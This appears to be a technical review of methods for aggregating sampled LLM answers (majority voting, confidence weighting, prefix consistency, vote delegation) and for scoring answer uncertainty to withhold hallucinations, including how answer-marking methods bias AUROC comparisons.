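Given enough samples, majority voting returns the right answer if that answer is more probable than any single wrong one, even if its probability is below one half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are diverse.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that no two wrong samples agree. The right answer then wins if it appears at least twice. If each sample has a 0.30 probability of being right, this happens in 85% of runs with ten samples and 99% of runs with twenty. Now suppose that one common mistake has a probability of 0.40 and the other wrong answers, with a total probability of 0.30, still never agree. The right answer beats the common mistake in about 28% of runs with ten samples and only about 10% with a hundred. Voting is therefore less accurate here than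 taking a single sample, which would be right 30% of the time, and adding more samples lowers its accuracy further.

Accuracy under majority voting rises steadily with the number of samples, as the same guide states, but only if the right answer is the most likely one on every question or nearly every one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work in which accuracy first rose and then fell as samples were added. An equal mix of the two cases above gives this pattern. Accuracy is 30% with one sample, about 62% with twenty and about 55% with a hundred, counting ties as failures. Accuracy on the questions with scattered answers rises quickly and then levels off, while accuracy on the others keeps falling.

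How often wrong answers coincide is therefore as important as how common they are. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this as the chance that two wrong samples for the same question give the same answer:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ the number that give the wrong answer $a$. If six wrong samples split 4, 1 and 1, then $C$ is 12/30, or 0.40. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off, on five benchmarks. Reasoning raised $C$ in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model on the maths problems of MATH-500.

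This should make voting less useful for reasoning models. But reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500 the two effects roughly cancelled. Voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

### Picking the single best sample

A filter could also ignore how many samples agree and return the one with the highest per-token log-probability, which is also the one with the lowest perplexity. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compare to Correct*, using recent reasoning models and 32 samples per question. On the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition for school students, Qwen3 8B got 61.0% of problems right with this method and 81.5% with a majority vote. Qwen3 1.7B got 36.0% and 69.5%.

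The exception was LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where the lowest-perplexity sample beat the majority vote by one to two percentage points for all three model sizes. Two correct programs can look entirely different, so it may have been hard to tell which samples should count as votes for the same answer.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports the same contrast for self-certainty, which is related to per-token log-probability and measures how far the model's distribution over next tokens is from uniform. With 256 samples per question, taking the most certain sample's answer gave 73.9% accuracy, while using certainty to weight each sample's vote gave 79.6%.

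Per-token log-probability still contains some information that the count misses. Hua and colleagues looked at questions where the majority vote was wrong but at least one sample was right. In 70–92% of these errors, depending on the model and the test, paths to a right answer had higher per-token scores than paths to a more popular wrong one in most pairwise comparisons. This range exaggerates the value of the score because it leaves out questions where the vote was right and the score might have favoured a wrong minority answer, so accuracy across all questions is a fairer measure.

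PGLA compares every path to one answer with every path to another and records only which has the higher score, so small differences between per-token scores are not a problem. With two answers, let $Y$ be the share of comparisons that the first wins minus the share that it loses. PGLA multiplies the first answer's votes by $e^{Y}$ and the second's by $e^{-Y}$. Suppose the first answer has four votes and the second has five, but the first wins 80% of comparisons, so $Y$ is 0.6. The adjusted scores are 7.3 and 2.7, and the first answer wins. If the votes were two and eight instead, the adjusted scores would be 3.6 and 4.4, and the second answer would still win.

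The next table gives the average accuracy of maths-specialised models on three sets of maths problems, with 64 or 128 samples per question.

| Model | Lowest-perplexity sample | Plain majority | Votes weighted by per-token probability | Majority with PGLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Math-Plus 1.8B | 17.2 | 17.9 | 18.1 | **20.5** |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B | 26.8 | 29.4 | 29.7 | **33.1** |
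| DeepSeek-Math-RL 7B | 22.7 | 33.1 | 33.2 | **33.8** |

Weighting votes by per-token probability made almost no difference, as Wang and colleagues had found four years earlier. Comparing the same scores pairwise gained up to 3.7 percentage points, though less than one for the DeepSeek model. No method that picks among samples can help when all of them are wrong, which was the case for 47% to 76% of the majority vote's errors.

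### Giving some votes more weight

If per-token weights are too similar to affect a vote, one remedy is to stretch them. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, turn each sample's confidence score $c_i$ into a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\theta}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\theta}}.$$

When $\theta$ is very large, all the weights are equal and the method becomes a plain majority vote. When $\theta$ is close to zero, the highest-scoring sample gets all the weight. The researchers tuned $\theta$ on a tenth of the questions, separately for each model and type of score.

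The tests covered nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, on two sets of maths problems and two broader sets of reasoning questions. Ten samples weighted by per-token probability did as well on average as 14.6 unweighted ones, which is 31% fewer samples. P(True), the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is right, was a better score. Ten samples weighted by P(True) matched 18.6 unweighted ones, which is 46% fewer. The accuracy gains over a plain majority vote at ten samples were small, at 0.8% and 1.1% in relative terms.

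Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked which property of a score predicts these savings. They paired right and wrong answers to the same question and measured how often the right one scored higher, which is essentially AUROC within a question.

| Score | Calibration error across questions | Right answer scores higher within a question | Samples saved, at ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates its answer 0 or 1 | **0.005** | 52.2% | 10% |
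| Model rates its answer from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Per-token probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | **62.3%** | **46%** |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for choosing among answers to the same question. A score that gives 0.95 to every answer on easy questions and 0.05 to every answer on hard ones can be perfectly calibrated, but it can't affect a vote because all the answers to a question get the same weight. Per-token probability had the worst calibration of the four scores but separated answers to the same question better than either kind of stated rating, although its 59% was not far above chance.

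Althoubi's results are less encouraging. He tested seven ways of weighting votes with eight models and five benchmarks, using eight samples per question. In none of the 280 combinations did weighting beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56% of cases.

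The two studies may not conflict. Taubenfeld and colleagues had about 17,000 questions and could detect an improvement of around 1%, while Althoubi's largest benchmark had 500 questions, and the average gain there was 0.15 percentage points. But his study gives a reason to distrust log-probabilities in newer models. When he fitted a combination of several scores to Qwen3 8B, a higher log-probability for the final answer's tokens raised the answer's combined score when reasoning was switched off and lowered it when reasoning was switched on.

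### Cutting the reasoning short and trying again

Prefix consistency weights each vote by sampling again instead of using the model's probabilities. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each reasoning path three-quarters of the way through and have the model finish it again. If the answer stays the same, it gets a full vote, and if it changes, the old and new answers each get a reduced vote, which is one eighth in the strictest version.

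This works because right answers tend to recur more often than wrong ones. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered olympiad-level science questions, right answers recurred 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. Right answers recurred more often in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four maths and science benchmarks.

In theory, this allows a right answer to win from a minority. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the right one has a probability of 0.45, and right answers reappear 60% of the time and wrong ones 40%. A plain majority eventually settles on the wrong answer. But the right answer appears twice in a row with probability 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27, compared with 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 for the wrong one. In general, if $r_C$ and $r_W$ are the rates at which right and wrong answers reappear, the right answer wins in the long run when its probability exceeds

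$$\frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W},$$

which is 0.40 in this case instead of 0.50.

The main practical benefit of prefix consistency is that it uses fewer tokens. Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens each method needed to come within 1% of the full improvement that majority voting can give over a single sample. Counting the regenerated text, prefix consistency needed 4.6 times fewer than plain voting in the median case and 21 times fewer in the best. At a fixed budget of a million tokens per question, it raised accuracy on the science questions from 49.5% to 50.8% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 14.1% to 17.4% for Ministral 3 14B.

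Weighting answers by per-token probability was less reliable in the same tests. On the Brumo 2025 maths competition, with a budget of 250,000 tokens, it raised Nemotron 3 30B's accuracy from 89.6% to 91.8% but lowered Ministral's from 66.9% to 66.3%. Prefix consistency raised both, to about 93% and 68%.

The method did not help Nemotron 2 9B on the science questions, where wrong answers reappeared almost as often as right ones (37.5% and 45.0%). It also requires access to the model's reasoning, because a program has to cut the reasoning off partway and have the model continue from that point. Many commercial providers hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary.

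### Letting uncertain groups pass on their votes

In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) borrow an idea from liquid democracy, in which voters can hand their votes to others. They drew 128 samples per question from Qwen3 1.7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, and split each question's samples into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. A group whose samples agree keeps most of its vote, while a group whose samples disagree passes most of its vote to groups with similar reasoning, which can pass it on in turn.

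On one philosophy question, ten groups gave a wrong answer and six gave the right one. The six reached their answer by similar reasoning, while the ten had little in common with one another. More than half of the ten groups' delegated votes went to the six, and the right answer won by 8.9 votes to 7.1.

Sakai and colleagues derive a condition for such reversals. Let $k$ groups form the majority $A$ and $m$ the minority $B$. Each side keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of its votes and sends a fraction $\lambda$ of the rest across to the other side. If all groups on a side behave alike, the minority wins when

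$$(k+m)\left(\frac{1-\alpha_A}{\alpha_A}\lambda_A - \frac{1-\alpha_B}{\alpha_B}\lambda_B\right) > k-m.$$

For the philosophy question, the left side of the condition is 5.4 and the right side is 4. It predicted the winner on 96.5% of the contested questions the researchers checked.

Delegation answered 42.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 40.7% for majority voting. This comparison probably favours delegation, because the baseline counted 16 group votes instead of 128 samples and marked every tie as wrong. Ties are fairly likely with 16 voters, and delegation nearly always breaks them, so some of the improvement may come from breaking ties. Counting all 128 samples would have been a stronger baseline. Delegation also doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, and it needs a second model to compare the reasoning.

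Delegation can also break a tie in favour of a wrong answer. On an engineering question, seven groups gave the right answer and seven gave the same wrong one. The samples in the groups with the wrong answer agreed with each other more, so those groups kept more of their votes and their answer was selected.

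## Which score best decides whether an answer should be withheld?

The tests below measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, using one answer to each of many questions. None includes all three scores. Most compare some form of log-probability with semantic entropy, and the evidence on cluster size comes mainly from closely related scores.

### Semantic entropy and the baselines it beat

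Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and it became the standard method for comparison after a larger study a year later. In that study, Farquhar and colleagues found that its AUROC averaged about 0.79 over 30 combinations of task and model. They report that it did better than all their baselines on questions ranging from web searches to maths and biology.

One of those baselines was naive entropy, a form of predictive entropy. It treats ten wordings of one answer much like ten different answers, so it was fairly easy to beat. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, both the 2023 and the 2024 study left out the simplest alternative, the log-probability of a single answer. The two studies' results are good evidence that grouping answers by meaning improves an entropy score, but they can't show that a filter needs several samples.

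The two studies also computed semantic entropy differently. The earlier version averaged the log-probabilities of the sampled meanings, while the later one weighted each log-probability by the meaning's share of the total. The two estimates should have the same expected value, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the new one worked much better. They also fixed token-handling bugs that had made the 2023 results much worse. Two studies of "semantic entropy" may therefore have tested quite different things.

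### One greedy answer against ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues ran the comparison that the earlier studies had left out. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B, six models in all. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems. Each model answered every question with greedy decoding, once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence. They tested how well each score predicted whether these answers were right. The entropies used ten further samples, drawn at whichever of three temperatures had worked best on separate questions.

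The first column below shows the average AUROC over all 18 comparisons. The other columns show averages of the published results for answers that a language model marked.

| Score | All comparisons | Short phrases | Sentences, base models | Sentences, tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.677 | 0.691 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalised | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.562 | 0.564 |
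| Semantic entropy | 0.690 | 0.701 | 0.559 | 0.588 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.578 | 0.605 |
| Semantic entropy, discrete | 0.707 | 0.709 | 0.598 | **0.613** |
| Total log-probability of the greedy answer | **0.721** | **0.720** | **0.637** | 0.597 |
| Per-token log-probability of the greedy answer | 0.691 | 0.713 | 0.546 | 0.548 |

Total log-probability did best overall, although it needs only the answer shown to the user. It beat every entropy measure in 13 of the 18 comparisons, and in five of those 13 its lead over the best entropy measure was statistically significant.

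Most of this lead comes from TriviaQA, where total log-probability averaged 0.725 and discrete semantic entropy 0.692. The gap was smaller on the maths problems, at 0.768 against 0.759, and on Natural Questions discrete semantic entropy was very slightly ahead, at 0.671 against 0.669. Discrete semantic entropy also scored higher in two of the three comparisons on full sentences from tuned models, which are the closest to how people use chatbots. The case for total log-probability is therefore strongest for short trivia answers.

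The last two rows are the most direct test of dividing by length. The greedy answer's per-token score did worse than its total score in all 18 comparisons. The difference was small for phrases, but for full sentences the per-token score was barely better than guessing. We would expect this if easy tokens dilute the doubtful ones in the average.

Normalisation nevertheless improved the overall averages of both entropies, probably because each entropy combines ten samples of different lengths. Without normalisation, one long sample with a very low log-probability can have a large effect on the result. But normalisation doesn't help reliably. For full sentences, it left predictive entropy almost unchanged, and Duan and colleagues found that it usually lowered the AUROC of an average over five samples.

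This comparison did not include cluster size. Discrete semantic entropy is a reasonable stand-in because it uses the same clusters, and both scores indicate the most confidence when all ten samples agree. However, the two can rank questions differently when the samples disagree.

The comparison also depends on how well the equivalence test works. Discrete semantic entropy trailed total log-probability by only 0.014 on average, so a better equivalence test, such as Hoche and colleagues' encoder, could plausibly reverse the ranking.

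The choice of score may affect a filter's accuracy less than it affects AUROC. When the filter withheld the worst-scored fifth of the answers, average accuracy on the rest was 72.9% with total log-probability and between 71.0% and 72.0% with the entropies. The scores differ much more in the computation they need, because the entropies require ten extra generations and some also require an equivalence test.

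### Counting samples that agree with the displayed answer

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) tested a score much closer to cluster size. Their exact-match rate is the share of the other samples that are identical to the displayed answer. This is the answer's cluster share under the strictest possible equivalence test, which treats "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" as different.

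They also tested several looser measures of agreement, including discrete semantic entropy and non-contradiction probability, which uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that the samples don't contradict the answer. The scores based on token probabilities were per-token probability and the probability of the least certain token, but not total log-probability. They asked GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro 1,000 questions from each of six sets and drew 15 extra samples per question, but could compute the token scores only for Gemini.

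The table gives F1 scores for Gemini. F1 combines precision, the share of released answers that are right, with recall, the share of right answers that the filter releases. The researchers tuned the thresholds on separate questions.

| Question set | Best sample-based score | Best token-based score | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | **0.81** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
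| ARC (multiple choice) | **0.95** | 0.93 | **0.95** |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.58 | 0.51 | **0.62** |
| SVAMP (maths) | **0.89** | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Natural Questions (open answers) | **0.57** | 0.56 | **0.57** |
| PopQA (open answers) | **0.53** | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The best sample-based score beat the best token-based one on all six sets, though often by only one or two points. Discrete semantic entropy was the best sample-based score on four sets and non-contradiction probability on the other two. Exact-match rate was never the best, even on multiple-choice and numerical questions, where different wordings should cause little trouble.

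F1 also depends heavily on how often the model is right, so scores in different rows are not comparable. Gemini answered 70% of the SVAMP questions correctly, so releasing every answer would give an F1 of 0.82. It answered only 28% of the Natural Questions correctly, so releasing every answer there would give 0.44. The best sample-based filter on Natural Questions released 64% of the right answers, and 51% of everything it released was right. The best token-based filter scored 56% on both measures.

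The probability of the least certain token was a better guide than the per-token average on four of the six sets. Adding easy tokens to an answer raises the average but doesn't change the minimum. The average did better on the two maths sets.

### A wider range of tasks

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, which covered summaries, computer code and software tool calls as well as questions. It used instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion, with five samples per question. A language model marked the answers, and the benchmark left out cases where the tested model declined to answer.

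One of the detectors is perplexity, which ranks answers exactly as per-token log-probability does. No detector counts clusters, but SelfCheckGPT comes close. In the version shown here, an entailment model estimates the probability that each of the five samples contradicts a given sentence of the displayed answer. SelfCheckGPT averages these probabilities for each sentence and uses the highest average as the answer's score. For a one-sentence answer, this is roughly the share of samples that fall outside the answer's cluster, except that samples unrelated to the answer don't count as contradictions.

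The next table averages the published AUROCs over the four models.

| Task | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.82 | **0.86** | 0.73 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.62 | **0.67** | 0.57 |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | **0.72** | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | **0.72** | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.58 | **0.63** | 0.53 |
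| Tool calls (xLAM) | **0.77** | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| All 17 datasets | **0.68** | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Perplexity and SelfCheckGPT were close overall, but each was clearly ahead on some tasks. SelfCheckGPT did better on trivia with all four smaller models, but not with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers tested on seven datasets. With that model, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and SelfCheckGPT had 0.72.

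Semantic entropy came last in every row, probably more because of how it was implemented than because of clustering. The benchmark weights each sample by its sequence likelihood, apparently without dividing by length. When the samples contain long reasoning, small differences at each token add up, and one sample can get nearly all the weight. The entropy is then close to zero even if all five samples give different answers, so the filter treats the model as certain of its answer. That would explain an AUROC of 0.53 on school maths. Counting the samples in each cluster avoids this problem.

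Another detector in the benchmark, LN-Entropy (length-normalised entropy), is misleadingly named because its published formula averages the samples' log-likelihoods without dividing by length. If these log-likelihoods are missing, the program uses the per-token score of the displayed answer instead. This seems to have happened often with Qwen3 8B, for which LN-Entropy and perplexity have identical AUROCs on 13 of the 17 datasets.

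None of the benchmark's published AUROCs is below 0.50, although several detectors are close to guessing and some should have scored slightly below 0.50 by chance. The evaluation probably reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round, so an AUROC of 0.53 is very weak evidence that a score works.

### Do the results carry over to small models?

In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested filters on models small enough to run on a laptop or phone. They used Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, compressed to four bits per parameter, and sampled five answers to each of 200 TriviaQA questions. The table gives AUROCs with 95% confidence intervals.

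| Score | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised token score | 0.72 (0.57–0.84) | 0.89 (0.82–0.95) |
| Word overlap with the samples | **0.84** (0.75–0.91) | 0.87 (0.77–0.97) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 (0.50–0.86) | **0.89** (0.80–0.96) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.72 (0.54–0.88) | 0.86 (0.72–0.96) |

Semantic entropy ranked last for Llama and first for Qwen. The researchers conclude that detector rankings do not transfer between models and even reverse, citing a rank correlation of −0.80. The data are too limited to support a reversal. Only 12 of Llama's answers and five of Qwen's counted as correct, so a single answer could move Qwen's AUROC by up to 0.2. The intervals overlap within each column, and two random orderings of four scores would disagree at least this strongly one time in six.

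Word overlap compares the displayed answer with the samples word by word and needs no entailment model, yet its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the two methods that use one. When answers are only a few words long, matching words is often enough to detect agreement. Word overlap still needs the five samples, so the only computation it saves is running the entailment model.

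### Why the best score changes with the task

The form of the answer probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. If the answer is a single option letter, its token probability is the probability of its meaning. With five samples, cluster size can only estimate that probability in steps of 0.2. A letter with probability 0.95 appears in all five samples 77% of the time, and one with probability 0.75 does so 24% of the time, so cluster size often gives them the same score. Log-probability always separates them, which fits perplexity's large lead on multiple-choice science questions.

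Much of the uncertainty in longer answers is about wording, and an entailment model can detect contradictions even when the wording varies. SelfCheckGPT's lead on summaries is consistent with this, although its AUROC of 0.63 is still poor.

Some errors affect only one or two tokens. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) give the example of a finance question whose answer was 15 December 2022. The model answered 15 December 2021. They also asked models to read amounts from handwritten cheques, where misreading one digit makes the answer wrong. Token probabilities can reveal uncertainty at that digit, while an equivalence test may barely distinguish two sentences that differ only in a digit.

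Pawar and colleagues drew ten samples per question and grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent a text's content). The share of hallucinated answers for which all ten samples fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts. In these cases, discrete semantic entropy is zero and cluster size is at its maximum of ten, so both scores indicate certainty in the false answer.

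Some of this agreement may come from the equivalence test. The minimum similarity for joining a cluster ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across datasets, and Hoche and colleagues had found that a general encoder gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs of answers that differed in the key fact. Pawar and colleagues also tested an entropy that uses the similarities directly instead of sorting answers into clusters. With GPT-5.4, it raised AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on the cheques, so the samples did contain useful differences that the clustering had discarded. With the older GPT-4.1 mini, however, this entropy was worse than guessing on the financial summaries.

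Length itself can also be a clue. In most of Pawar and colleagues' tests on SQuAD, where the right answer is usually a short phrase from a supplied passage, response length was the strongest signal. Total log-probability would benefit from this because it penalises length.

### Does combining scores help?

Token probabilities and agreement between samples fail in somewhat different cases, so a filter that uses both should be able to catch more errors. The simplest combination multiplies them. In CoCoA, the method of Vashurin and colleagues, the uncertainty of an answer $y$ is

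$$U(y) = u(y) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y, y_i)\bigr),$$

where $u(y)$ is the answer's negative log-probability, either in total or per token, and $s$ is its similarity to each of the $M$ samples. Suppose that two answers in the Australian example have a similarity of 1 if they name the same city and 0 otherwise. "Sydney" then has an uncertainty of 1.20 × 0.7 = 0.84, and "Canberra" has 1.61 × 0.5 = 0.80. The right answer comes out just ahead, although its log-probability alone is worse.

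When every sample agrees, the second factor is zero, so multiplying makes the score zero however improbable the answer is. Using similarities between 0 and 1 reduces this problem, because differently worded answers rarely have a similarity of exactly 1.

Pawar and colleagues compared CoCoA with three methods of their own. TopK, which needs no labelled answers, adds the average uncertainty among the leading candidates for each token to the variance of per-token log-probability across the samples. The other two learn from labelled answers. The gated method uses semantic entropy if the samples form several clusters and a classifier based on token probabilities if they form only one. The stacked method gives a single classifier all the information, including the number of clusters and the length of the responses.

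The comparison covered seven datasets and four models, Llama 3.3 70B and three from OpenAI, the newest being GPT-5.4. This gave 26 usable combinations of dataset and model. The stacked method led or tied for the lead in 11 of them, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five and the gated method in three. Semantic entropy and similar scores led in only one. The best stacked variant was within 0.05 AUROC of the leader in 20 of the 26.

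This is encouraging for combinations, but not conclusive. The datasets had between 30 and 200 questions, and on every one the top method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's. The comparison also included three variants of the stacked method and only one of TopK, which gave stacking more chances to come first. The study did not test the log-probability of the displayed answer by itself, so its results don't show how much the combinations improve on the score that takes the least compute.

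The two versions of CoCoA allow a comparison between total and per-token log-probability. With GPT-5.4, the version that uses the total had the higher AUROC on four datasets, the per-token version had the higher AUROC on two, and they tied on one. Their average AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.65, respectively. This agrees with the results of Aichberger and colleagues, but the evidence is much weaker than theirs.

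The gated method sometimes did surprisingly badly, with an AUROC of 0.41 on the financial summaries, possibly because it ranks scores from two different scales together. With ten samples, a nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33, while the classifier returns a probability between 0 and 1. A question on which all the samples agree could therefore easily rank as more doubtful than one on which they disagree.

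Bouchard and Chauhan tried a simpler combination, a weighted average of their scores with the weights tuned on graded answers. In the F1 results above, it beat the best individual score on GSM8K, tied with it on two sets and fell slightly short on the other three. The average is still useful, because nobody knows in advance which individual score will be best for a given set. Combining the scores with logistic regression instead did worse than most of the individual scores.

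Duan and colleagues raised an answer's score when other samples resembled it, which also helped and required no labelled data. Combining an answer's probability with its similarity to other samples therefore often helps, but the gain depends on how the scores are combined, and the combination requires both token probabilities and several samples.

The choice also depends on how many correct answers an operator is willing to withhold. Pawar and colleagues measured how many hallucinations each method caught while flagging between 1% and 15% of the correct answers. On the ambiguous questions, TopK caught the most at limits of 1–3%, and CoCoA caught the most at higher limits. Raising the limit from 5% to 15% caught many more errors on the finance questions, the cheques and SQuAD, but made little difference on the financial summaries. An operator with a few hundred graded answers can compare the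 scores at the limit they intend to use.

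## Does the way answers are marked decide which score wins?

An AUROC is less reliable when answers are marked inaccurately. Researchers rarely check thousands of answers by hand, so they use a program to compare each one with a reference answer. The program may count shared words, compare embeddings of the two texts, or use a language model as a judge.

ROUGE-L, a widely used measure of word overlap, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, precision divides it by the length of the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean. An answer counts as right if its F1 exceeds a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. If the reference is "Canberra", an answer of $n$ words that includes this word has a recall of 1, a precision of $1/n$ and an F1 of $2/(n+1)$. "Canberra" therefore scores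 1, while "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is also correct but scores 0.29, so it counts as wrong even at a threshold of 0.3.

### Random errors lower every result

Suppose a careless marker flips each mark with probability $p$, whatever the answer. AUROC compares an answer marked right with one marked wrong. If right and wrong answers are equally common, both marks are correct with probability $(1-p)^2$. Both are false with probability $p^2$, and the comparison then runs backwards. Otherwise the two answers are really of the same kind, so the result is a coin toss. Ielanskyi and colleagues add up these cases. If $A$ is the true AUROC, the measured one is

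$$A(1-p)^2 + (1-A)p^2 + p(1-p) = A(1-2p) + p.$$

At $p = 0.1$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. The better score still wins, but by less, so detecting the difference takes more questions.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a version that also covers unequal groups. It simplifies to

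$$0.5 + (A - 0.5)(a + b - 1),$$

where $a$ is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the marker flips a tenth of the marks. The "wrong" pile then holds 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so $b$ is only 0.5, and an AUROC of 0.80 falls to about 0.65. Careless marking therefore does more damage when the model is usually right.

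The ranking of the scores stays the same even if the marker makes more errors on right answers than on wrong ones, as long as the errors within each group are unrelated to the scores. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends an earlier theorem of this kind to some errors that depend on the individual item.

### Errors that follow length

Marking can change which score wins if the marker's errors and a score depend on the same thing, such as answer length. In a set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, with half of each group short and half long, a score that measures only length has an AUROC of 0.50. If the marker rejects 20 of the 50 long right answers and makes no other mistakes, the length score's AUROC rises to 0.60, although the score still contains no information about truth. A useful score that is unrelated to length, with a true AUROC of 0.80,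 falls to 0.75. Errors on only a tenth of the answers therefore halve the gap between the two scores.

Santilli and colleagues prove that a score looks better than it is if the marker tends to accept wrong answers that the score rates as certain and reject right ones that it rates as uncertain. Word overlap rejects long answers, and total log-probability rates long answers as uncertain, so marking by word overlap makes total log-probability look better than it is.

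To measure how the marking method affects the ranking of scores, one study tested 8 uncertainty scores with 7 marking methods, using 4 question sets and 4 models of about seven billion parameters. The models answered each question in one brief sentence. Answer length alone was competitive when answers were marked by word overlap or embeddings, but it came last when a language model marked them. The rankings of total log-probability and perplexity also changed considerably.

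To find out which marks to trust, the researchers had four people mark each of 450 answers. Language-model judges matched the human marks best, along with AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. ROUGE-L recall came next, when an answer had to contain the whole reference to count as correct. Recall doesn't penalise long answers, but a model could be marked correct by listing several candidates. Some of the other methods didn't agree with the human marks at all, because a badly chosen threshold gave nearly every answer the same mark.

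### Is length ever a real clue?

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between marking by word overlap and marking by a language model. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 when ROUGE-L marked the answers and 0.584 when GPT-4o mini marked the same answers. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, which put it ahead of perplexity. With Llama 3.1 8B, neither score changed by more than 0.04.

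Mistral's drop is odd because its perplexity tended to be lower for longer answers, so marks that penalise length should have made perplexity look worse, not better. None of the AUROCs in the main comparison is below 0.50, as in the OpenHalDet benchmark, so the evaluation may have reversed scores that ranked answers the wrong way round.

However, length was still useful in this study even when the judge marked the answers. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over three question sets, with five worked examples in the prompt.

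| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | **0.784** | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | **0.732** |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |

For Mistral, an answer's token count worked better than perplexity. Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because a model adds context and elaboration when it lacks the answer. They also counted refusals as wrong, and a refusal probably takes more words than a name or a date. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single sentence, so length may have varied too little to be informative.

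A correlation between length and error can therefore be real, and a filter may reasonably use it. The correlation distorts the comparison only when the marking method creates it.

### What happens to the case for total log-probability?

Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may have inflated the rank of total log-probability in LM-Polygraph, a 2023 benchmark that used ROUGE-L and another similarity measure. Duan and colleagues found that normalisation usually lowered AUROC, but they marked answers by word overlap or embedding similarity, so the same bias may have favoured the unnormalised score.

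Aichberger and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss. They used a language-model judge as well as word overlap, and total log-probability also led on short phrases when the judge marked them, so word overlap can't explain that lead. But their comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from a real link between length and error. Li and colleagues checked this for multi-agent systems and found that total log-probability was a weaker guide among answers of similar length.

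### Judges make systematic errors too

A language-model judge can bring back the length bias if its instructions are too strict. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish between asking a judge whether the reference supports everything in the answer and asking whether everything in the answer is true. If the question is what colour a clear sky is and the reference is "Blue", the answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" fails the first test but passes the second.

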